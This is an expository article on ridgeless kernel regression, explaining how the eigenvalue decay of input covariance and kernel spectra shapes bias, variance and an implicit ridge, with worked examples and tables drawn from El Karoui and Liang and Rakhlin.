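# Kernel regression without a ridge: how the eigenvalue decay of the inputs governs its error, and when the error vanishes

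## Kernel regression without a ridge, and what counts as vanishing error

Regression is the task of estimating a function from noisy examples of it. A statistician has n pairs (x_i, y_i), where each input x_i is a list of d numbers and each label y_i is a single number, and assumes that

y_i = f*(x_i) + ε_i,

where f* is the unknown target function and ε_i is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The aim is a function f̂ that lies close to f* on fresh inputs. Kernel regression builds f̂ out of a kernel, a function K(x, x') that measures how similar two inputs are. Its standard form, kernel ridge regression, keeps f̂ from following the noise by adding a penalty on complicated functions, the ridge. Ridgeless kernel regression drops the penalty. It returns a function that passes through every training label exactly, noise included, and among all such functions it picks the one with the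 smallest norm.

Textbooks long advised against fitting the training data exactly when labels are noisy. Researchers began to question this advice around 2017, after *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that image-classification networks could fit completely random labels with zero training error, and that the same networks still predicted well when trained on the true labels. A bound that depends only on the network's flexibility cannot explain the difference, since the flexibility is the same in both cases. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from this puzzle. Kernel methods raise it too. Zhang and colleagues also computed the kernel solution that exactly fits a training set of handwritten digits, and adding a ridge did not improve its test error. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand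 Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, found the same on six real and two synthetic data sets, even with corrupted labels. They argued for studying kernels first because the kernel solution can be written down.

### The estimator in closed form

A kernel is symmetric and positive definite, which means that for any set of distinct inputs the matrix of values K(x_i, x_j) has only positive eigenvalues. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x−x'‖²/2h²) and the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x−x'‖/h), both with a bandwidth h, are the usual examples. (The linear kernel ⟨x, x'⟩ satisfies a weaker condition that allows zero eigenvalues.) Each kernel has its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. Its members are weighted sums f = Σ_i a_i K(z_i, ·) with arbitrary centres z_i, together with the limits of such sums, and the squared norm of a sum is

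‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j K(z_i, z_j).

The inner product in this space has a special property: the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the function K(x, ·).

Kernel ridge regression minimises Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + ρ‖f‖² over the whole space, with ρ > 0 the ridge. The space may be infinite-dimensional, but the search comes down to n numbers. Split a candidate f into a combination of the functions K(x_1, ·), …, K(x_n, ·) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder is zero at every training input, by the property just mentioned, so it changes nothing in the fit and only adds to the norm. The minimiser therefore has no remainder. Write X for the training inputs, Y for the vector of labels, K(X,X) for the n × n kernel matrix and K(x,X) for the row of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. What is left is to minimise ‖Y − K(X,X)a‖² + ρ aᵀK(X,X)a over the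 coefficients a, and the answer is a = (K(X,X) + ρI)^(-1)Y. Letting ρ go to zero gives the ridgeless estimator:

f̂(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)^(-1) Y.

*Just Interpolate* (Liang and Rakhlin, 2018) starts from this formula and assumes that K(X,X) is invertible. The same function also minimises ‖f‖ subject to f(x_i) = y_i for all i, and its squared norm is YᵀK(X,X)^(-1)Y. If K(X,X) is singular, as it is for a linear kernel with more samples than dimensions, an exact fit is generally impossible.

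Infinitely many functions in the RKHS fit the data, and kernel regression without a ridge selects the one with the smallest norm. Belkin and colleagues add that this choice doesn't have to be imposed, because gradient descent on the squared loss converges to the smallest-norm solution when it starts from the zero function. If it starts from a function with a component outside the span of the K(x_i, ·), it cannot reach that solution, because the updates never change that component.

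Two points are enough to see the mechanism. Take the Laplace kernel exp(−|x−x'|) on the line, with training inputs 0 and ln 2. Then K(0, ln 2) = 1/2 and the kernel matrix has rows (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3/2, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1/2. Suppose the target equals 1 throughout this region and the noise happens to be +0.5 and −0.5, so Y = (1.5, 0.5). Solving gives coefficients (5/3, −1/3), hence

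f̂(x) = (5/3) exp(−|x|) − (1/3) exp(−|x − ln 2|),

which equals 1.5 at 0 and 0.5 at ln 2, as it should. The squared norm is 7/3. Of this, 4/3 comes from the signal (1, 1) and 1 from the noise 0.5·(1, −1), although the noise vector has only a quarter of the signal's squared length. Labels that alternate between neighbouring inputs lie along the small eigenvalue and are expensive to fit. A ridge of 1/2 would shrink the signal component by a factor (3/2)/(3/2 + 1/2) = 3/4 and the noise component by (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2, so it would suppress noise more than signal. At ρ = 0 both factors are 1 and this protection is gone.

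However, a small norm does not by itself explain good prediction. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed their digit images with wavelets, the norm of the exact-fit solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved. Comparing norms across kernels or preprocessing methods is therefore of little use in explaining test error. An explanation also requires knowing how the kernel's eigenvalues are distributed and which of the corresponding eigenfunctions make up the target.

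### Why wide neural networks lead back here

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied neural networks whose hidden layers become infinitely wide. For a network f_θ with parameters θ_p they defined a kernel that compares two inputs through the network's gradients,

Θ(x, x') = Σ_p (∂f_θ(x)/∂θ_p)(∂f_θ(x')/∂θ_p).

Under gradient descent with very small steps on the squared loss, the vector u of network outputs on the training inputs obeys du/dt = −H(u − Y), where H is the matrix of Θ-values on those inputs. Normally H drifts as the parameters move. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit it converges to a fixed matrix and stays there during training. The equation is then linear, and u approaches Y exponentially, fastest along the large eigenvalues of H. At the end of training the network computes

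f_∞(x) = Θ(x,X)Θ(X,X)^(-1)Y + [f_0(x) − Θ(x,X)Θ(X,X)^(-1)f_0(X)],

with f_0 the network at its random start. The bracket has mean zero over random starts and vanishes on the training inputs. The first term is the ridgeless estimator with kernel Θ.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that a sufficiently wide finite network, fully trained, makes nearly the same prediction as ridgeless regression with this kernel at any given test input. They also computed the kernel exactly for convolutional networks and reached 77% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set. Comparable finite networks scored five or six percentage points higher, so the kernel accounts for much, but not all, of what such networks do.

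### Two spectra under one name

Kernel regression involves two lists of eigenvalues. The first depends only on the inputs and consists of the eigenvalues s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ s_d of their covariance, which for centred inputs is the d × d matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ]. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along one principal direction.

The second belongs to the kernel and the input distribution together. The kernel's integral operator T turns a function f into the function

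(Tf)(z) = E_x[K(z, x) f(x)],

with x drawn from the input distribution. It has eigenfunctions e_i, orthonormal under that distribution, and eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ …, and the kernel decomposes as K(x, z) = Σ_i λ_i e_i(x) e_i(z). One can read this as a linear kernel on the features √λ_i e_i(x), whose second-moment matrix is diagonal with entries λ_i. If f has coefficients f_i in the basis of eigenfunctions, its squared RKHS norm is Σ_i f_i²/λ_i. This is the two-point example over again, for the whole distribution: a component along a small eigenvalue is expensive.

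For the linear kernel K(x, z) = ⟨x, z⟩, the two lists of eigenvalues agree. Applying T to a linear function f(x) = ⟨v, x⟩ gives (Tf)(z) = E[⟨z, x⟩⟨x, v⟩] = ⟨z, Σv⟩. So if v is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s_j, then f is an eigenfunction of T with the same eigenvalue.

With the quadratic kernel K(x, z) = ⟨x, z⟩², the kernel spectrum no longer matches the input spectrum. Suppose the inputs have two independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variances s_1 = 1 and s_2 = 0.1. Expanding the square gives the features x_1², √2·x_1x_2 and x_2². The mixed feature is uncorrelated with the other two and contributes the eigenvalue 2s_1s_2 = 0.2. The second-moment matrix of the two squares has rows (3s_1², s_1s_2) = (3, 0.1) and (s_1s_2, 3s_2²) = (0.1, 0.03), and its eigenvalues are about 3.003 and 0.027. The input spectrum is therefore 1, 0.1, while the kernel spectrum is 3.003, 0.2, 0.027.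 The kernel has more eigenvalues over a wider range, and each is roughly the size of a product of two input variances.

The literature uses "spectral decay" for both the eigenvalues of the input covariance and those of the kernel, so a statement such as "fast decay helps" is ambiguous unless it specifies which. Liang and Rakhlin vary the "spectral decay" of their data by changing the eigenvalues of the input covariance. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, use the same phrase for the decay of the kernel eigenvalues. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, point out that the classical theory assumes a power law directly for the kernel spectrum, and that in linear models a power law in the inputs is automatically one in the features. The exponent α describes the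 kernel eigenvalues in Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, but the input covariance in Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), *Learning between the peaks*. Below, α is the input exponent, in s_j ∝ j^(-α), and p is the kernel exponent, in λ_i ∝ i^(-p).

Each list also has an empirical version computed from the sample, using the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n for the inputs and those of K(X,X)/n for the kernel. These approach the population values when d is fixed and n is large. They may not when d is comparable to n, and Liang and Rakhlin's simulations show input spectra where the sample and population versions look quite different.

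### Splitting the error

We measure error by the excess risk, E_x[(f̂(x) − f*(x))²], the mean squared difference between the fitted function and the target on fresh inputs. It equals the prediction error on fresh noisy labels minus the noise variance σ², which no method can remove. "Vanishing error" means that the excess risk goes to zero.

To see what that requires, write the labels as Y = f*(X) + E, with E the vector of noise, and insert this into the closed form:

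f̂(x) − f*(x) = K(x,X)K(X,X)^(-1)E + [K(x,X)K(X,X)^(-1)f*(X) − f*(x)].

Square both sides and average over the noise while holding the inputs fixed. The cross term drops out because E has mean zero. Averaging over x as well, for independent noise of equal variance, leaves variance plus bias:

V = σ² · E_x‖K(X,X)^(-1)K(X,x)‖²,

B = E_x[(K(x,X)K(X,X)^(-1)f*(X) − f*(x))²].

Liang and Rakhlin prove this as a lemma and stress that it is an equality. Both terms are non-negative, so the excess risk vanishes only if each of them does, and a lower bound on either one settles the matter negatively. V does not involve the target and B does not involve the noise. (B does still depend on the random draw of inputs; a split that averages over the inputs too would count some of it as variance.)

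In the two-point example, the prediction at the fresh input x = 2 ln 2 is exactly half the second label. With a target of 1, the prediction is too low by 1/2 on average, so the squared bias there is 1/4, and the variance is σ²/4. At a training input, the bias is zero and the variance is σ².

With noise-free labels, only B remains. The fitted function is then the orthogonal projection of f*, within the RKHS, onto the span of the K(x_i, ·). Each new data point can only enlarge the span, so the norm of the remainder, f* minus the fit, cannot grow. For a fixed continuous, bounded kernel and a fixed target in its RKHS, the remainder goes to zero as the inputs fill out their distribution. This argument gives no rate, and it does not apply if the dimension grows with the sample size, because the target and the space then change too.

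The hard case is label noise whose variance σ² stays fixed as n grows. An interpolating function differs from f* by ε_i at the i-th training input. Its excess risk can vanish only if it is close to f* almost everywhere else, so that the noise appears only as narrow spikes around the data. Whether the smallest-norm interpolating function does this depends on the kernel eigenvalues.

### Benign, tempered, catastrophic

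Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by the limit of their expected excess risk as n → ∞ when the labels are noisy. Overfitting is benign if the risk tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. They took the term "benign" from work by Bartlett and co-authors on linear regression, and added the tempered class because many interpolating methods, including trained networks, seemed to fit neither extreme. In one dimension, joining noisy points with straight lines is tempered, and passing a polynomial of ever higher degree through them is catastrophic. Smoothing with a kernel that becomes infinite at zero distance is benign, and its graph has the spikes described above.

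The classification describes the error in the limit of large samples, so a catastrophic method may still do tolerably at a given sample size. It also doesn't identify the cause of the error. If a method misses part of the signal at every sample size, its error can also tend to a positive constant, so one should check B before attributing a tempered result to V.

### Three ways to let the sample grow

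The most traditional limit lets n grow while d, the input distribution, the kernel and every λ_i stay fixed. Mallinar and colleagues regard this as the realistic limit, since practitioners collect more data for a task whose dimension does not change. Ridgeless regression does worst in this limit. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) proves that benign overfitting does not occur for a broad class of kernels, even if the bandwidth adapts to the data.

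Liang and Rakhlin work in the proportional regime, where n and d grow together and n/d stays bounded above and below. Each value of d gives a new problem with its own covariance and kernel eigenvalues, so vanishing error becomes a property of a sequence of problems.

Rizzi and colleagues work in the polynomial regime, n ≈ d^κ, which includes the proportional regime as the case κ = 1. The quadratic kernel illustrates why larger κ is needed. A general quadratic function of d variables has about d²/2 coefficients, and when all input directions have equal variance, no small subset of these coefficients stands out. A sample proportional to d is too small to determine them, so n must grow like d² for a kernel to learn the quadratic part of a target.

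A real data set has a single n and a single d, so it doesn't determine which limit applies. Liang and Rakhlin's digit experiments, for example, used about 10,000 images of 784 pixels. We can treat this as n/d ≈ 13, as n ≈ d^κ with κ ≈ 1.4, or as a large sample in a fixed dimension. These choices can lead to different predictions about the effect of more data.

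## How a nonlinear kernel supplies its own ridge

Without a ridge, the formula K(X,X)^(-1)Y amplifies noise wherever the kernel matrix has eigenvalues close to zero. In high dimension, a nonlinear kernel can keep all of them away from zero. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved the result behind this for inner-product kernels,

K(x, x') = h(⟨x, x'⟩/d),

where h is a smooth function of one variable. In the proportional regime, their n × n kernel matrix is close to

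c·11ᵀ + β·XXᵀ/d + γ·I,

with 1 the vector of ones. The first term is constant and the second is the matrix of a linear kernel. The third has the same form as the term ρI in ridge regression, which is why γ is called the implicit ridge. El Karoui read the result mainly as a warning that nonlinear methods may behave like linear ones when the dimension is high. Liang and Rakhlin used it to explain why interpolation with a kernel can work.

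### Where the identity term comes from

Let the inputs be centred, and let t = Tr(Σ)/d be the average variance of a coordinate. For two independent inputs, ⟨x_i, x_j⟩/d has mean zero and variance Tr(Σ²)/d². If the largest eigenvalue of Σ stays bounded, this variance is at most a constant divided by d, so the typical off-diagonal value has size d^(-1/2). The diagonal value ‖x_i‖²/d has mean t and differs from it by a similarly small amount.

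Off the diagonal, then, h acts on numbers close to zero, where h(u) ≈ h(0) + h'(0)u. On the diagonal it acts on numbers close to t. The matrix h(0)·11ᵀ + h'(0)·XXᵀ/d reproduces the off-diagonal entries well, but its diagonal entries are about h(0) + h'(0)t instead of h(t). The difference is nearly the same for every input:

γ = h(t) − h(0) − h'(0)t.

Adding γ·I repairs the diagonal and leaves the other entries alone. So β = h'(0), and c is h(0) plus a small correction that comes from the quadratic term. If h equals its Taylor series on the relevant range, subtracting the first two terms gives

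γ = h''(0)t²/2 + h'''(0)t³/6 + …,

the sum of all terms of degree two and above. A linear kernel has no such terms, so its γ is zero. Inner-product kernels that are positive definite in every dimension have no negative Taylor coefficients, so for them any nonlinear term makes γ positive.

With h(u) = exp(2u), n = d = 1,000 and Gaussian inputs with Σ = I, a typical off-diagonal u is about ±0.03, where exp(2u) and 1 + 2u differ by 0.002. On the diagonal, where u is about 1, exp(2u) is 7.39 and 1 + 2u is 3, so γ = 4.39. The quadratic Taylor term contributes 2 of this, the cubic term 1.33 and the higher-order terms 1.06. The eigenvalues of 2XXᵀ/d run from almost 0 to about 8. Adding γ means those of the kernel matrix run from about 4.4 to 12.4, apart from one near 1,000 that comes from the constant term. With a linear kernel, the smallest eigenvalues would be close to zero.

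The kernel's features also show this. Each Taylor term of degree two or more corresponds to products of input coordinates, which far outnumber the samples when n ≈ d. The vectors of these products for different inputs are almost orthogonal and have about the same length, so their matrix of inner products is close to a multiple of the identity. As Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) put it in *Deep learning*, the higher-degree parts effectively behave as noise in the regressors.

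### Why the quadratic term needs a separate argument

Because the matrix has n² entries, small errors in each can add up to a large error overall. We therefore measure the error by its spectral norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute eigenvalue. If two symmetric matrices differ by ε in spectral norm, each ordered eigenvalue of one lies within ε of the corresponding eigenvalue of the other. So if c and β are non-negative, the smallest eigenvalue of K(X,X) is at least γ − ε, which bounds its inverse.

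The cubic terms are harmless. Their entries have size d^(-3/2), so even the square root of the sum of all their squares, which is an upper bound on the spectral norm, has size n·d^(-3/2) and vanishes. For the quadratic terms the same calculation gives n/d, which doesn't vanish. El Karoui therefore splits the squares (⟨x_i, x_j⟩/d)² into their mean, Tr(Σ²)/d², and fluctuations around it. The mean is the same in every entry, so it goes into the constant term:

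c = h(0) + h''(0)Tr(Σ²)/(2d²).

In the example, the correction changes c only from 1 to 1.002, but the matrix 11ᵀ has eigenvalue n = 1,000, so leaving it out would cause an error of 2 in the spectral norm. The fluctuations have both signs and largely cancel. They are not independent, because entries in the same row share an input. If they were, a matrix with entries of size 1/d would have spectral norm of order √n/d, or d^(-1/2). El Karoui handles the dependence by computing the expected trace of the fluctuation matrix's fourth power, which bounds the fourth power of its norm, and showing that it goes to zero.

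Liang and Rakhlin omit the factor 1/2 from c, so their approximating matrix, as written, has an error that does not vanish. This error does not affect γ, and it lies along the vector of ones, where the eigenvalue is already of order n if h(0) is positive.

### How a fit can interpolate and still act like ridge regression

An interpolating fit can approximate a ridge fit because the diagonal entries matter only at the training inputs. Write L for the matrix c·11ᵀ + β·XXᵀ/d. The coefficients of the ridgeless fit are approximately

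a = (L + γI)^(-1)Y.

At a fresh input x, every kernel value K(x, x_j) behaves like an off-diagonal entry, so the prediction is approximately Σ_j (c + β⟨x, x_j⟩/d)a_j. This sum is the prediction of ridge regression with the kernel c + β⟨x, x'⟩/d and ridge γ. At a training input x_i, the kernel value K(x_i, x_i) is a diagonal entry, which adds γa_i to the prediction. Since Y = La + γa, this term equals the residual of the ridge fit, and the total is y_i. The interpolating function is therefore a nearly linear ridge fit with a spike at each training input.

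Multiplying the kernel by a constant does not change the ridgeless fit, so the strength of the implicit ridge is better measured by γ/β, its size relative to XXᵀ/d. An explicit ridge adds to the implicit one. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) finds that when the target is a random neural network, the best explicit ridge makes the sum of the two match the target's noise-to-signal ratio, where "noise" includes the part of the target that a linear fit can't capture. If the kernel is very nonlinear, the implicit ridge alone can exceed this ratio. The best explicit ridge is then negative, and zero is better than any positive value. This happens, for example, when the target is a two-layer network with the smooth tanh activation and the kernel comes from the more nonlinear sign activation.

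An implicit ridge can also be far too strong. El Karoui considers the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x−x'‖²) without dividing the squared distance by the dimension d. Distances between independent inputs then grow with d, and the kernel matrix converges to the identity very quickly. The ridgeless fit is close to zero except for narrow spikes at the training points.

Dividing the squared distance by d avoids this. The kernel exp(−‖x−x'‖²/d) is the product of exp(2⟨x, x'⟩/d), exp(−‖x‖²/d) and exp(−‖x'‖²/d). All squared norms are close to td, so the last two factors are nearly constant, and the Gaussian kernel behaves much like the exponential kernel exp(2⟨x, x'⟩/d) multiplied by exp(−2t). For a general kernel f(‖x−x'‖²/d), El Karoui expands f around 2t, the typical scaled squared distance, which gives β = −2f'(2t) and γ = f(0) − f(2t) + 2t·f'(2t). For f(u) = exp(−u) and t = 1, β is 0.27 and γ is 0.59.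 The ratio γ/β is 2.19, the same as for the exponential kernel.

### Faster decay of the input covariance weakens the ridge

The input covariance enters γ only through the average variance t. If the largest eigenvalue of Σ is fixed at 1, faster decay of the other eigenvalues lowers t. For small t the quadratic term dominates the Taylor series, so

γ/β ≈ t²·h''(0)/(2h'(0)),

provided that h'(0) and h''(0) are not zero. For h(u) = exp(2u) the factor in front of t² is exactly 1.

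| t | γ | γ/β | t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 2.19 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.718 | 0.359 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0214 | 0.0107 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.000201 | 0.000101 | 0.0001 |

Reducing t from 1 to 0.1 therefore divides γ by about 200. The linear part shrinks only in proportion to t, so the ridge also weakens relative to it. In the example with n = d, setting Σ = 0.1·I gives kernel eigenvalues between about 0.02 and 0.82, again excluding the one for the constant. The largest of these is about 38 times the smallest, compared with less than 3 times at t = 1.

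Liang and Rakhlin use t² as the value of γ/β for this kernel. For three input spectra in dimension 2,000, all with largest eigenvalue 1, they report implicit ridges of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.005, from slowest to fastest decay. The approximation is good for the third spectrum, but for the first, where t ≈ 0.86, the exact ratio is about 1.45, nearly twice the reported value. For a power law s_j = j^(-α) with α between 0 and 1, t is of order d^(-α), so the implicit ridge falls like d^(-2α).

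This assumes that the kernel's scale stays fixed while the covariance changes. If one divides the inner product by Tr(Σ) instead of d, the diagonal argument is close to 1 for every covariance whose variance is spread over enough directions, and γ = h(1) − h(0) − h'(0) no longer depends on the decay. Rescaling the inputs or choosing the bandwidth to suit them has the same effect. A weak implicit ridge therefore results from the covariance and the kernel scale together. The next section describes how it affects the error bound.

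### Assumptions and the size of the error

El Karoui's theorem requires n/d to stay bounded above and away from zero, the largest eigenvalue of Σ to stay bounded, and t to converge. The inputs must have the form x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the coordinates of z are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, variance one and slightly more than four finite moments. The function h needs three continuous derivatives near 0 and one near the limit of t. For kernels of the distance, the theorem requires slightly more than five finite moments, and smoothness only near the typical distance.

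The theorem gives convergence in probability without a rate. Liang and Rakhlin make it quantitative, for z with 8 + m moments. With probability at least 1 − δ − d^(-2), and for d large enough, the spectral norm of the error is at most

d^(-θ)·(δ^(-1/2) + (log d)^0.51), with θ = 1/2 − 2/(8+m).

For light-tailed inputs, such as Gaussian ones, m is effectively infinite and the error is about d^(-1/2), up to the logarithm. For inputs with barely more than eight finite moments, the error is larger, about d^(-1/4). At d = 784, the dimension of the digit images, these powers are 0.036 and 0.19.

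Controlling the inverse of the kernel matrix requires this error to be below γ/2. A large enough d ensures this when t is fixed, but the condition may never hold if t falls with d. In the power-law case, γ is of order d^(-2α), so the bound d^(-1/2) drops below γ only for α < 1/4. The true error probably also shrinks as t falls, since all inner products become smaller, but a bound in terms of d alone cannot show this.

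The assumption least likely to hold for real data is that the coordinates of z are independent, and Liang and Rakhlin call it strong. El Karoui has a version of the result without it, which applies when smooth functions of the inputs concentrate around their medians. This covers the uniform distribution on a sphere and some distributions on curved surfaces. However, that version doesn't guarantee an implicit ridge, because it only shows that the histograms of the eigenvalues agree in the limit. A few eigenvalues could still approach zero without changing the limiting histogram, and even one would make the norm of the inverse grow without bound.

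Both versions also imply that all inputs lie close to a sphere and are nearly orthogonal to each other. El Karoui recommends checking this by plotting histograms of ‖x_i‖²/d, which should be narrow, and ⟨x_i, x_j⟩/d, which should be concentrated at zero. If the norms vary widely, h(‖x_i‖²/d) does too, and each training input gets a different amount of ridge.

### What later work relaxes

*On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010), also by El Karoui, treats inputs that are the sum of a low-dimensional signal and high-dimensional noise. The kernel matrix can then be approximated using a kernel matrix of the signal alone, so the approximation remains nonlinear. Do and Vu extended the limits for the eigenvalue histogram to rough kernels and to kernels that change with the sample size in *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (2012).

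Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) relax the link between n and d in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*. They replace d with the effective dimension Tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, and let n grow as any fixed power q of it. Their results cover Gaussian kernels, neural tangent kernels of any depth and the Laplace kernel. The Laplace kernel, which isn't smooth at zero distance, needs a separate proof that the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix stay above a positive constant. With larger samples, the kernel matrix is close to a polynomial of higher degree plus a multiple of the identity from the remaining terms. Their method gives a degree of at most 2q, rounded down. For q = 1 this allows a quadratic part, although El Karoui's finer argument shows that a linear one is enough.

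*A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar, 2025) lowers the degree to 4q/3, rounded down, for Gaussian inputs with a general covariance. Its proof replaces one of the two inputs in each off-diagonal entry with an independent copy, instead of computing traces of high powers. The replacement changes the expected norm by at most a constant factor. With the original inputs held fixed, the matrix is then a sum of independent random matrices, to which standard inequalities apply. *Recovery of latent inner products from an anisotropic Gaussian random geometric graph* (2026) adapts the same method to the expected squared norm.

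For q = 1, Kaushik and colleagues recover the linear approximation with an error of Tr(Σ)^(-1/2), up to logarithms, when the largest eigenvalue of Σ is 1 and the kernel divides inner products by Tr(Σ). The sample size must then be proportional to Tr(Σ) rather than d. For example, with s_j = j^(-1/2) and d = 10,000, the trace is about 200, so the relevant sample sizes are in the hundreds. Rizzi and colleagues note that for power laws with α < 1, the effective dimension still diverges, but more slowly than d. For α > 1, the trace stays bounded, a few directions hold most of the variance, and ‖x‖²/Tr(Σ) no longer converges to 1, so the argument for a common ridge fails.

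These results are more general, but they cover only Gaussian inputs, and the degree 4q/3 is probably not the best possible. The conjectured degree is q rounded down, which researchers have proved for uniform inputs on the sphere and on the binary hypercube. The two values first differ at q = 1.5, where 4q/3 allows a quadratic part and the conjecture only a linear one. Kaushik and colleagues prove that an expansion in Hermite polynomials of the inner product, the usual choice for Gaussian variables, cannot close this gap, even for Σ = I. They close it for Σ = I by separating each input into its length and direction and using polynomials suited to the sphere. The right expansion for a general covariance is still unknown.

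## What the decay of the input covariance does to variance and bias

Faster decay of the input covariance weakens the implicit ridge, so the fit should absorb more label noise. It also leaves less variance in the minor input directions, so the fit should miss less of the signal. Liang and Rakhlin (*Annals of Statistics*, 2020) combine both effects in one upper bound on the excess risk. In this bound, very fast decay makes the variance large, very slow decay makes the bias large, and the best decay lies in between. The bound holds after small repairs, but exact calculations show that it greatly exaggerates the effect of decay on the variance when n is larger than d, and that its bias term is useful only for nearly constant targets.

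### The bound

The theorem covers kernels K(x, x') = h(⟨x, x'⟩/d) with K(x, x) ≤ M. It requires the same assumptions as the quantitative linear approximation, including a bounded n/d and 8 + m moments. It also requires that the largest eigenvalue of the input covariance, ‖Σ‖, be at most 1 and that the target f* lie in the RKHS.

There is no explicit ridge here, so let ρ now stand for the implicit one, ρ = γ/β. Let ŝ_j be the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d, which for centred data are n/d times those of the sample covariance. Let λ̂_j be the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K(X,X), in decreasing order. For large enough d, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ − d^(-2) over the training inputs, the excess risk averaged over the label noise is at most V̄ + B̄ plus a remainder, where

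V̄ = (8σ²‖Σ‖/d) · Σ_j ŝ_j/(ρ + ŝ_j)²,

B̄ = ‖f*‖² · min_k [ (1/n)·Σ_{j>k} λ̂_j + 2M·√(k/n) ].

The remainder has order d^(-m/(8+m)) + n^(-1/2), up to logarithms. (Strictly, the matrix in V̄ also contains the kernel's constant term, which has little effect when the data are centred.)

In V̄, each direction contributes s/(ρ+s)², which is about 1/s when s is much larger than ρ and about s/ρ² when s is much smaller. The contribution peaks at 1/(4ρ) when s = ρ, so a positive ridge ρ caps it. With a linear kernel, ρ is zero and a tiny sample eigenvalue can contribute an arbitrarily large amount. B̄ is small if a few eigenvalues dominate the kernel matrix, because a small k then leaves little in the tail. Both terms depend only on the training inputs, apart from σ² and ‖f*‖, so one can compute the bound for a given data set by guessing those two values.

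### Where the two terms come from

The proof for the variance starts from the exact expression V = σ²·E_x‖K(X,X)^(-1)K(X,x)‖² and replaces the kernel matrix with its linear approximation. Once the approximation error is below γ/2, the norm of K(X,X)^(-1) is at most 2/γ, and the replacement costs only a constant factor. The proof also replaces the vector K(X,x) with βXx/d. Averaging over x turns xxᵀ into Σ and leaves

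(σ²/d) · Tr[ (ρI + XXᵀ/d)^(-2) · XΣXᵀ/d ].

Finally, Liang and Rakhlin replace Σ with ‖Σ‖ times the identity, which gives the sum in V̄. This last step treats fresh inputs as if they varied as much along every direction as along the first. (The proof leaves the constant h(0) out of K(X,x). Restoring it adds only the cost of estimating a mean, which is of order σ²/n.)

The bias proof needs neither the linear approximation nor a high dimension. Without noise, the fit is the projection of f* onto the span of the functions K(x_i, ·). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared error at x is at most ‖f*‖² times the squared RKHS distance from K(x, ·) to that span. Projecting onto only the k leading eigendirections of the kernel matrix cannot reduce this distance, and the average squared distance over the training inputs is then exactly (1/n)·Σ_{j>k} λ̂_j. A uniform concentration argument extends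 this to new inputs, adding a term of order √(k/n) and another of order √(log n/n). In the proof, the second term is also multiplied by ‖f*‖², although the theorem's statement omits this factor. Because of the Cauchy–Schwarz step, the bound depends on f* only through its norm, whatever directions f* lies in.

### Covariances for which both terms shrink

Liang and Rakhlin evaluate the bound for h(u) = exp(2u) and Gaussian inputs, where t = Tr(Σ)/d is the average input variance and ρ ≈ t². They set k = 0 in the bias and drop the kernel's constant part, although dropping it strictly requires k = 1. This gives B̄ ≈ ‖f*‖²·(h(t) − h(0)), which is t + ρ up to constants if the norm is fixed. When n is much larger than d, V̄ is of order Tr(Σ^(-1))/n. When d is larger than n, capping every term of V̄ at 1/(4ρ) gives n/(4ρd). The table omits constants, σ² and ‖f*‖².

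| Input covariance | Variance bound | Bias bound | Both vanish when |
|---|---|---|---|
| εd eigenvalues equal to 1, the rest 0 | εd/n | ε | n > d and ε → 0 |
| one eigenvalue equal to 1, the rest ε | d/(εn) | ε | n/d → ∞ with ε = (d/n)^(1/2) |
| s_j = j^(-α), 0 < α < 1 | d^(1+α)/n | d^(-α) | n grows faster than d^(1+α) |
| Tr(Σ)/d = (n/d)^(1/3) | (n/d)^(1/3) | (n/d)^(1/3) | d/n → ∞ |

In the first row, the inputs have εd dimensions instead of d. For the power law, the two terms balance at n = d^(1+2α), where the bound is n^(-α/(1+2α)). This rate is slow. With α = 1/5, the bound is n^(-1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many samples.

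To compare decays numerically, Liang and Rakhlin use the family

s_j = (1 − ((j−1)/d)^η)^(1/η),

in which a small η means fast decay. (They write κ for η.) They use d = 100 when n exceeds d, and d = 2,000 when it doesn't. The next table omits the factors 8σ² and ‖f*‖².

| Decay | ρ | Bias bound | Variance bound, n = 5d | n = 20d | d = 5n | d = 20n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, η = 1/e | 0.005 | 0.08 | 14.29 | 9.50 | 3.98 | 0.71 |
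| linear, η = 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| slow, η = e | 0.75 | 1.62 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

As decay slows, the variance bound falls and the bias bound rises. Without a larger k, the bias bound is the average of the kernel's diagonal minus the constant part. This quantity is nearly the same at every sample size, so the bound cannot show any benefit from more data.

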